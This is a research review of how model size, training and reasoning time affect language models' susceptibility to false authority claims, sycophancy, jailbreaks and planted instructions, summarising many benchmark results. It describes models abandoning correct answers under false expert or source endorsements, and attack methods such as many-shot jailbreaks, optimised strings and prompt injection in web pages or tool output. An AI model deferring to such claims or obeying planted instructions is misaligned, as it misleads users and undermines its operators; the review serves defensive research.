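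The table shows results for four of the models on one set of medical exam questions. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the person endorsed a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no endorsement | First-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 8B | 54.3% | −1.9 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.3% | +2.4 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
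| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.3% | +18.1 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | +4.2 | +3.1 | −4.5 |

All four models did worst when the physician endorsed the wrong answer. Oddly, Qwen2.5 14B became much more accurate when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and the DeepSeek model lost 12.7 points when the student endorsed the right one. Perhaps these models treated a beginner's opinion as a sign that the answer was wrong. The added endorsement could also have changed how they answered in general.

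Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models, but they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. The maths results are also hard to interpret, because the models scored only 18% to 36% without any endorsement, and random guessing among five options would score 20%.

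In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) let models reason and attached false statements of authority to wrong answers in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. Averaged over the four subjects, DeepSeek-V3 lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, lost 11. Llama 3.3 70B lost 14 points, while a reasoning model DeepSeek made from it lost 20. The models in each pair are the same size, so training alone can change the effect of an authority claim by more than 40%, in either direction.

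### Verified sources and self-declared experts

A wrong answer can also come from a document or search result presented as reliable. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a short note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of eight models then abandoned their correct answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they had got right without the note.

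They then compared the note with a user who claimed to be an expert in the field and endorsed the same wrong answer. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each cue added to the share of wrong answers on a separate set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Correct answers lost to the "verified source" | Rise in wrong answers, source | Rise in wrong answers, user |
|---|---|---|---|
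| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the self-declared expert but often followed the source. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the user was only "pretty sure" of the answer, while the source's claim was stated without doubt. Kumar and Chopra addressed this in a further test on three open models by naming the speaker first and then quoting the same claim in both cases. The source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 percentage points.

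The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded how each cue changed a model's internal activity, then removed that pattern while the model answered. The table shows how much removing it changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Pattern removed | When a source endorsed the answer | When a user endorsed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
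| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each pattern mainly affected the model's response to the matching cue. In OLMo 3.1, however, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user pattern did. In a fourth model, OLMo 2, the researchers could not separate the source pattern from the model's general manner as an assistant.

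Trust in sources therefore seems partly separate from agreement with users, and training that reduces one may not reduce the other. If so, even if sycophancy changes with model size, trust in false sources may not change in the same way. Kumar and Chopra tested only one model size from each family, so their results can't show whether it does.

### False citations

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Another language model judged whether each reply was factually wrong. The paper's main result is that adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate in every model.

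| Model | Error rate, true claim with invented citation | Rise over the same claims with no citation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 |

The citation supported a true claim, so a model that simply trusted citations should have become more accurate. The extra errors may have occurred because models detected something wrong with the citation and rejected the claim along with it. Khurana and colleagues instead describe the errors as models denying facts under pressure from authority.

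False claims with invented citations are a better test of deference, and the citation's effect varied by model. It lowered the error rate by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, raised it by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no clear difference in DeepSeek. These effects are small compared with those of the "verified source" note.

The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference, even though the models in the other experiments responded to a person's seniority and to more authoritative wording. Models may have learned what "professor" implies but not how obscure journals rank, or citing any journal may carry enough authority.

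The paper concludes that larger models are no more resistant. It comes closest to testing size by comparing Gemma 3 4B with Gemma 4 31B, but these models come from different generations. The larger model's error rate rose more but ended slightly below the smaller one's. With one model per generation, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

### Different sizes of the same model

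Few studies compare how models in the same family respond to authority claims, and the studies by Mammen, Kumar and Khurana do not. The clearest comparisons come from *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), which gave models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects. In the test condition, the user claimed relevant professional experience and confidently endorsed a wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose that option.

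| Family | Sizes | Chose the endorsed wrong answer, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 94%, 69%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 79%, 40% |

With each increase in size, models resisted the claim better, as the Qwen2.5 graders did when told that an expert had checked a solution. The test on climate claims was an exception, but the smallest Gemma 3 model's answers in that test probably didn't depend on the prompt. An authority claim can't mislead a model that doesn't use the prompt, so susceptibility may rise with size among very small models and fall after that.

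Small models also get more questions wrong without any pressure, and some of those errors would match the endorsed answer by chance. This explains little of the trend. Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 44% of the time before the claim. If its errors were spread evenly, it would have picked the endorsed answer on about 19% of questions, far below the observed 94%.

A bigger problem is that Celebi and colleagues compared the expert's claim with no claim, not with the same claim from someone without credentials. Larger models also tend to be better at resisting wrong suggestions from ordinary users, so the trend may have nothing to do with authority. The grading results are slightly more specific to authority, because the effect of the sentence about the grader's past marks did not show the same steady decline with model size.

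Differences between model generations can be larger than any of these. GPT-4 chose the endorsed wrong answer 80% of the time, GPT-4o mini 18% and GPT-5 4%.

### The argument from in-context learning

The case for expecting larger models to be more susceptible can be set out as three premises:

1. Larger models learn better from the prompt.
2. The effect of an authority claim depends on that learning.
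3. Safety training does not offset the effect.

If all three held, and nothing else that changes with size worked against them, false authority claims should have more effect on larger models.

The first premise has reasonable support, mainly from the larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family and the flipped-label experiments. However, size did not change the exponent on two harmless tasks in an older family.

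The second premise is much weaker. The exponent describes how much a model's response changes as examples are repeated, but an authority claim usually appears once. In the power law, *n*<sup>−*a*</sup> equals 1 for a single example whatever the exponent *a*, so a larger exponent would not make a model easier to move with one example. The law was not meant to cover authority claims, but it shows that fast learning from hundreds of examples need not mean a strong response to one cue.

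A model's response to a title may depend more on what it learned in training than on what it learns from the prompt. Its training text shows that physicians are usually right about medicine, and it can apply this the first time a physician appears in a prompt. Mammen and colleagues found some evidence for this. They compared a model's internal activity on answers written in the style of an expert and of a beginner, without any titles. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity made models less likely to follow a wrong answer endorsed by a physician. The models apparently connected the title with a more general representation of expertise that they already had.

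Kumar and Chopra's results also support this. When they added their authority pattern to OLMo 3.1's activity, with no source in the prompt, the model abandoned up to 58.8% of its correct answers. The figures for the other four open models were 10.6% to 32.7%, though the researchers don't consider the lowest, Gemma 4's, reliable. A model must still read the prompt to connect a source's title to the answer that source endorses, but that is a simpler skill than inferring a new rule from examples.

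What a model already knows also weakens the argument. Suppose a question has four options, and an expert is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The expert's endorsement of a wrong option should then multiply the odds of that option against the correct one by 0.8 ÷ (0.2/3) = 12. The table applies this to two models with invented starting probabilities.

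| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of the endorsed wrong answer | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Odds for the correct answer before the endorsement | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Odds for the correct answer after the endorsement | 1 to 4 | 2.25 to 1 |

The expert's endorsement has the same weight in both models, but only the small model changes its answer. The large model would keep its answer even if the endorsement had twice the weight. A larger model could therefore respond more strongly to authority and still be misled less often, at least on questions it can already answer well. This protection doesn't extend to claims about a user's job, because the model has no prior information about it.

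### Many examples against persuasion on Claude 2.0

If authority claims and repeated examples worked through the same ability, models vulnerable to one should tend to be vulnerable to the other. Anil and colleagues provide a partial test. They ran many-shot attacks against Claude 2.0 using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and compared the results with those that HarmBench's creators had published for other attacks on the same model.

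| Attack on Claude 2.0 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 128 examples | 31% |
| Best of the other automated attacks | 2% |
| Persuasive rewording | 0% |
| Attacks written by people | 0% |
| Plain requests | 0% |

This comparison holds the model and its safety training fixed, but the judges differed. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4, and HarmBench's creators used their own classifier. When the two disagreed on a sample of replies, GPT-4 usually rated the reply harmless, so the difference probably made the many-shot attack look weaker. Claude 2.0's training stopped persuasive rewording but not a long run of examples, so a model can evidently be susceptible to one without the other.

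The result is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it first appears, because the many-shot attack used 128 examples and a persuasive request is a single message. In the earlier tests on Claude 2.0, attacks with four harmful examples also succeeded less than 1% of the time. The contrast may therefore reflect the amount of text favoring a harmful answer, as well as the kind of text. Persuasion also covers many techniques besides authority, and Zeng and colleagues found that every attack they tried did poorly on Claude models. Because the comparison covers only one model, it cannot show whether model size matters.

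### Training models to rank instructions

The third premise is about training. To counter false commands, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user's messages, and the user's messages outrank text returned by tools such as a web search. A user who claims to be the developer should then gain no extra authority, because the claim is still in a user's message.

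Most tests of the hierarchy use openly conflicting instructions rather than false claims of identity, so they measure something slightly different. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts one formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as a minimum of ten sentences and a maximum of four. The table shows how often models followed only the system message's rule.

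| Set-up | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system message | 6.8% | 14.2% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| The same, with the task repeated there | 6.6% | 4.9% | 54.2% | 31.3% |
| The same rule, marked as one to follow always | 10.8% | 31.7% | 49.4% | 63.8% |
| Average, including longer prompts | 10.1% | 16.4% | 45.8% | 40.8% |

On average, the larger Llama model followed the system message somewhat more often than the smaller one, but GPT-4o followed it less often than GPT-4o mini. The third row, which is the most relevant to the argument from in-context learning, shows the effect of stressing that the model must always follow the rule. This helped the larger Llama model by 17.5 points and the smaller one by 4.0, and it helped GPT-4o by 16.8 points and GPT-4o mini by 6.7. In both pairs, the model thought to be larger responded more to a statement of priority.

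This is the best evidence that larger models give more weight to text claiming authority, but it is limited. The difference almost disappeared for Llama when the prompts were longer, and it shrank to about three points for the GPT-4o pair. The statement was also genuine and in its proper place, and a larger model might be just as good at detecting that a similar statement in a user's message has no authority.

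Explaining the whole hierarchy in the prompt, including which sources to put first, seems to do little. *IHEval* (2025) tried this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and found no noticeable improvement. If models could easily learn a ranking from the prompt, this should have worked, so they probably have to learn to follow the hierarchy mainly through training.

Training can do much to offset any tendency for better learning from the prompt to make false authority claims more effective. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions, with new attacks generated during the training. Its average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of general ability. The model's size stayed the same, so the improvement came from training. The study covers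 only one model, so it doesn't show whether the same training would work as well on a larger or smaller one.

More recent models generally follow the system message over conflicting user instructions, but they are less reliable at ignoring instructions planted in tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 combinations of model and setting. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with the user, and followed the user's request 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with instructions planted in tool output. Overall scores varied widely, from 32.9% to 97.8%. No published test appears to compare models of different sizes from one family that were all trained the same way to rank instructions.

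Several models in that study were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring planted text that changed the facts they reported. The hierarchy covers which instructions a model should follow, but it doesn't help the model decide which statements to believe. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could ignore an instruction on a web page to change its task and still believe false claims on the same page. Training models to reject false commands may therefore do little to stop them from believing false endorsements.

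So the third premise is false for some models and some claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost unaffected by the "verified source", and GPT-5.4 had learned to discount a self-declared expert but not a verified source. So far there is no known reason for this kind of training to fail more often as models grow.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would need one developer to train a model in at least five sizes, using the same data and the same later training for each. The developer would save a copy of each model before safety training, after it, and after further training on which instructions take priority.

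Researchers would first measure how fast each copy learns from harmless examples. They would then measure its response to authority, separately for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Test condition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An expert endorses a wrong answer | "A physician thinks the answer is B" | The same opinion from a person with no stated job |
| A qualified person needs help | A borderline request from someone in a relevant profession | The same request from someone in an unrelated profession |
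| The developer gives an order | A user's message that claims to come from the developer | The same order without the claim |

The researchers would measure the authority effect as the difference in the log-probability of the unwanted response between the test condition and its comparison. This removes the effect of the suggestion itself, which existing size comparisons do not do. They would also report how often the response changed, and would match the endorsement questions by each model's initial confidence. Including true endorsements and genuine developer instructions would show whether a model that resists false claims also ignores genuine ones.

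Even if susceptibility to false authority claims clearly rose with model size, that would not prove that in-context learning was the cause, because many abilities improve together as models grow. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to change how well a model learns from its prompt while keeping its size fixed. One way to do this is symbol tuning, which trains models on arbitrary labels and made them follow flipped labels more readily. If the argument is right, a symbol-tuned model should also give more weight to a false expert than an otherwise identical model does. If only its response to repeated examples changes, the second premise is wrong.

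A further condition could give the physician a track record by showing 1, 4, 16 or 64 of their earlier answers in the prompt, either mostly right or mostly wrong. In-context learning clearly matters here, and it could protect the model, because a model that learns faster from the prompt should stop trusting an unreliable physician sooner.

Outside researchers could try a smaller version with open models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two OpenAI models that run at the same three levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the larger model scores 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the smaller scores 85.3%, so there should be plenty of questions that both get right. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and without control of the training, outside researchers could not be sure that size had caused any difference they found.

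## Separating model size from training, attacker effort and reasoning time

Even models from the same family usually differ in more than size. Howe and colleagues estimate that Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen2.5 model on about 18 trillion tokens of text and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion. Safety training may also differ. Testing can add further differences, because researchers often run small models on their own hardware and use large ones through a commercial service.

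In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 12 models the same 400 harmful requests twice, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. These prompts came from collections that include persuasive ones. The table covers the two model families that Pal tested at three sizes.

| Model | Success, plain request | Success, jailbreak prompt | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
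|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 6.0 |

The attacks worked less often on larger models in both families. But the larger models also complied less with the plain requests, and the jailbreak prompts' effect on the odds of compliance varied less across model sizes than the percentages did. On average, the change in odds was slightly greater for small models. Pal calculates that this difference would almost vanish if the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful and missed 10% of the harmful ones. Those error rates are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the larger models may have been safer mainly because they refused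 more to begin with.

Several other things varied along with size. Pal ran most of the small models in a compressed form and accessed the large ones through outside services, left each model's sampling settings at their defaults, and used Llama models from two releases. The judge also agreed least with a human reviewer on the models with the highest jailbreak success rates. Training could also matter more than size. Of the jailbreak prompts, 25.4% worked on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, less than half the rate for Llama 3.2 3B.

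HarmBench had earlier found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. One reason Pal gives for the disagreement is that the newer study includes much smaller models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 fell further between 7 and 72 billion parameters than between 0.5 and 7 billion.

A controlled comparison would keep the training data, safety training, numerical precision, sampling settings, attack and judge the same at every model size. Safety training could be matched by number of examples or by computation, and the attack by number of tries or by computation. Each example and each try takes more computation on a larger model, so researchers have to choose which to hold constant, and their choice can change the result.

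### Film reviews, spam and refusals

Howe and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They used Pythia, a family of ten open models all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. After they adapted each model to choose between two labels, the models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The six classification tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two assistant replies, choosing the more harmless of two assistant replies, checking whether two passwords matched, and deciding which of two words was longer. Even the smallest Pythia model scored above 85% on four of them, so a low attack success rate was unlikely to mean that a model couldn't do the task. The two tasks about assistant replies were harder, and no model reached 75% on either.

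The attacks added a short string of tokens to the prompt. A search program chose the string to make the model make mistakes, and the string usually looked like gibberish. In the strongest attack, the program used the model's weights to guide the search.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it worked better against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one, and size made no difference on the word length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more resistant on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. None of these classifiers had gone through safety training.

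For the seventh task, refusing harmful requests, the researchers used the versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained as assistants. The attack succeeded less often with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the assistants had received safety training and larger models learn more from it. They may be right, but this test differs from the others in the task as well as the training, and Alibaba may not have trained every size the same way.

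### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by attacking their classifiers and then training them on the attacked examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. In each round they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

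Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation, so they were more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each round of training takes about 1,500 times as much computation. To match the smallest model's robustness with the same computation, it would have to get there in 1/1,500 as many rounds, and it needed far more than that.

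Some of the larger models' sample efficiency came from being more robust before training began. Models of different sizes then improved at similar rates, so those that started out more robust reached any given target sooner.

Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack changed. The researchers trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the strings came 90% of the way through the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones often kept less. When the strings came at the start, no model was reliably protected. However, training on random strings protected small models against optimised strings more than it protected large models.

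Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation. For each Pythia model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a spam classifier, and how this rises with the computation spent on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attack computation ∝ (training computation)<sup>*s*</sup>

with *s* below 1 at every size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. When both sides double their spending, then, the attacker gains ground. The comparison sets training, which a developer pays for once, against the cost of attacking a single input, so the rates of growth matter more than the absolute amounts.

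The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, a large enough model could take more effort to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, since the classifiers had at most 12 billion parameters.

### What an attack costs

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks on Qwen2.5 assistants by the number of arithmetic operations they required. It compared optimised strings with two attacks that required less computation, one that used stock jailbreak templates and one in which another model kept rewording the request. Each attack had up to ten steps. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests.

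| Attack | Cost, 0.5B | Cost, 3B | Cost, 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewording | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The optimised attack required 20 times as many resources on the largest model as on the smallest, and its success rate fell by 26 percentage points. Ehghaghi and colleagues write that success rates stayed similar across sizes, but this is true only of the other two attacks.

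An attack can require much more computation without becoming much less successful, because the success rate doesn't measure how many steps the attack took or how much computation each step used. Suppose that a template works on half the requests at the first try against a small model, but needs three tries to reach half against a large one. After ten tries, both success rates could be close to 100%. Each try against the large model also takes more computation. The 7B model is about 15 times as large as the 0.5B one, so much of the 20-fold increase would occur even if the optimised attack needed no extra steps.

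The compute needed for the template attack rose less steeply, by a factor of 2.8, partly because the attack includes a judge that checks every reply and uses the same amount of compute whatever the target's size. These factors are rough. By the paper's formula, one check by the judge should take about 32 trillion operations, but the table lists a total of only 8.2 trillion for the template attack on the smallest model.

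An attacker can also save some effort by working on a small model first. Strings optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3 8B. The success rate soon levelled off, so further optimisation on the small model would have helped little.

Training stage affected the template attack's success more than model size did. In Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned to imitate good responses, 67% after training on preferences between responses, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5, increasing the size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the success rate by only five percentage points.

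For low-effort attacks, the number of attempts may matter more than the effort spent on each one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes attacks that repeat a request in many variations, up to about 10,000 times, against mid-sized open models. Most of the 400 requests eventually succeeded. The average success rate did not follow a fixed power law, and the hardest requests largely determined how it approached 100%. A test with few attempts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a patient attacker.

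### From optimised strings to persuasion and examples

Optimised strings exploit quirks in how a model processes text, whereas persuasion and examples depend on what the text means. A larger model could be less sensitive to optimised strings but just as responsive to a good argument. In Ehghaghi's results, size gave much more protection against optimised strings than against the rewording attack, which is the closest of the three to persuasion. Within a model family, the results for optimised strings probably overstate how much size protects against attacks written in readable text.

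Training against one kind of attack may not protect a model against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that Alibaba had given extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language. Rewording succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the version with extra training. Templates succeeded about as often against both (86% and 83%), but the success rate of optimised strings was higher after the extra training, at 67% compared with 36%. Adversarial training nearly eliminated one kind of attack on Howe's classifiers, while early training against many-shot attacks mostly delayed them. These two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack.

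The figures for attacker effort apply even less well. Writing a persuasive message takes the same work whatever the target's size, and a company, not the attacker, usually runs the model. A many-shot attack takes more computation on a larger model, but if larger models need fewer examples, as in the Claude 2.0 family, the attacker has less text to prepare. Measuring effort in arithmetic operations would then make the larger model look better protected than it is.

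The need to measure the starting point and fix the number of attempts does carry over. The choice of attacker also matters, because the capability-gap model implies that a more capable target may be safer only if attackers don't improve as well.

### Time to reason

Reasoning time is easier to isolate than size because a model can reason for longer or shorter with the same weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied reasoning time in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks.

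In one many-shot attack on arithmetic, the attacker placed examples of wrong answers in a part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any given number of examples, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, sometimes after rising at first. For example, when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the model gave that answer less often with very little time to reason than with slightly more. With so little time, it probably couldn't work out and follow the pattern, so here too a lack of ability could look like resistance.

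Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that planted instructions in web pages. In another test, 40 people tried to get o1-preview to break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They wrote 20 successful prompts for each level of reasoning, and the researchers then tested each level with the prompts from the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
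|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, though the middle three levels hardly differed.

Reasoning helped less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. Many-shot attacks rarely worked on plainly harmful requests, but success reached 25% when the researchers reworded the requests to ask how people had done such things in the past. Longer reasoning did not reliably lower that rate. An automated attacker that kept revising its prompts also succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues point out that some of the reworded requests may have been acceptable to answer, in which case answering them was not a failure.

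More reasoning does not always help in an individual case. The attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the models reasoned longest than in typical cases, perhaps because the models got stuck in unproductive loops. A prompt that made the models reason less left o1-mini more vulnerable than o1-preview.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar division in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. The prompt had told it to ignore such instructions, so it had a clear rule to apply. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% however long it reasoned.

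The benefit disappeared when Wu and colleagues counted unwanted text anywhere in the reasoning as a failure. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token is another chance for unwanted text to appear. This matters if an attacker can read the reasoning or if the model uses tools before it finishes reasoning.

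Reasoning may do little for refusals because the model's answer is largely determined before reasoning begins. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning, with 76% to 88% accuracy when refusals and compliance were weighted equally. Turning reasoning on left the model's usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where decisions did change, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model improved on both kinds of request.

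Training also affects how much a model gains from reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images to attack models that read them. Extra reasoning gave one 20-billion-parameter model little protection until the researchers had trained its image-processing part to withstand such changes. The size of the language model stayed the same, so the difference came from training. It is uncertain whether the same holds for persuasive text.

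Larger models can be more susceptible than smaller ones when an attacker puts text directly into their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the smallest models in three families best resisted misleading text inserted this way.

### Frontier models and outside filters

The strongest current models are hard to include in a comparison by size. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish parameter counts for its Claude models, and it runs some of them with classifiers, separate programs that block or redirect risky requests. A low attack success rate could be due to the model, the classifiers or both.

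System cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' abilities and safety, sometimes give results with and without such protections. VentureBeat summarised the results for planted instructions in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. The results were very different when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on.

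| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The safeguards removed about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. In the coding environment, the safeguards can't explain the result, though the restrictions on what the model could do may have helped. The attempts were far from independent, since ten independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

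Newer Claude models appear to resist planted instructions better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in this respect. Because the two models are from different generations, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Outside tests of Claude Fable 5, also from June 2026, have a further problem because its safeguards pass some requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a set of agent tasks described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8. These scores measure ability, but a test of persuasion or false authority would mix the two models' answers in the same way. When someone claimed to have broken through Fable 5's protections soon after its release, Anthropic disputed the claim and stressed the strength of its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's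 *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The security company Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly the same safety score in its own tests. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained its refusals. Many of the empty responses may have come from the classifiers. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether Fable 5 itself recognised the attacks.

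Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Running the same attacks on both would measure the effect of the extra safeguards, because the weights are the same. To measure the effect of size, Anthropic would have to run those attacks on models of several sizes with the safeguards switched off.
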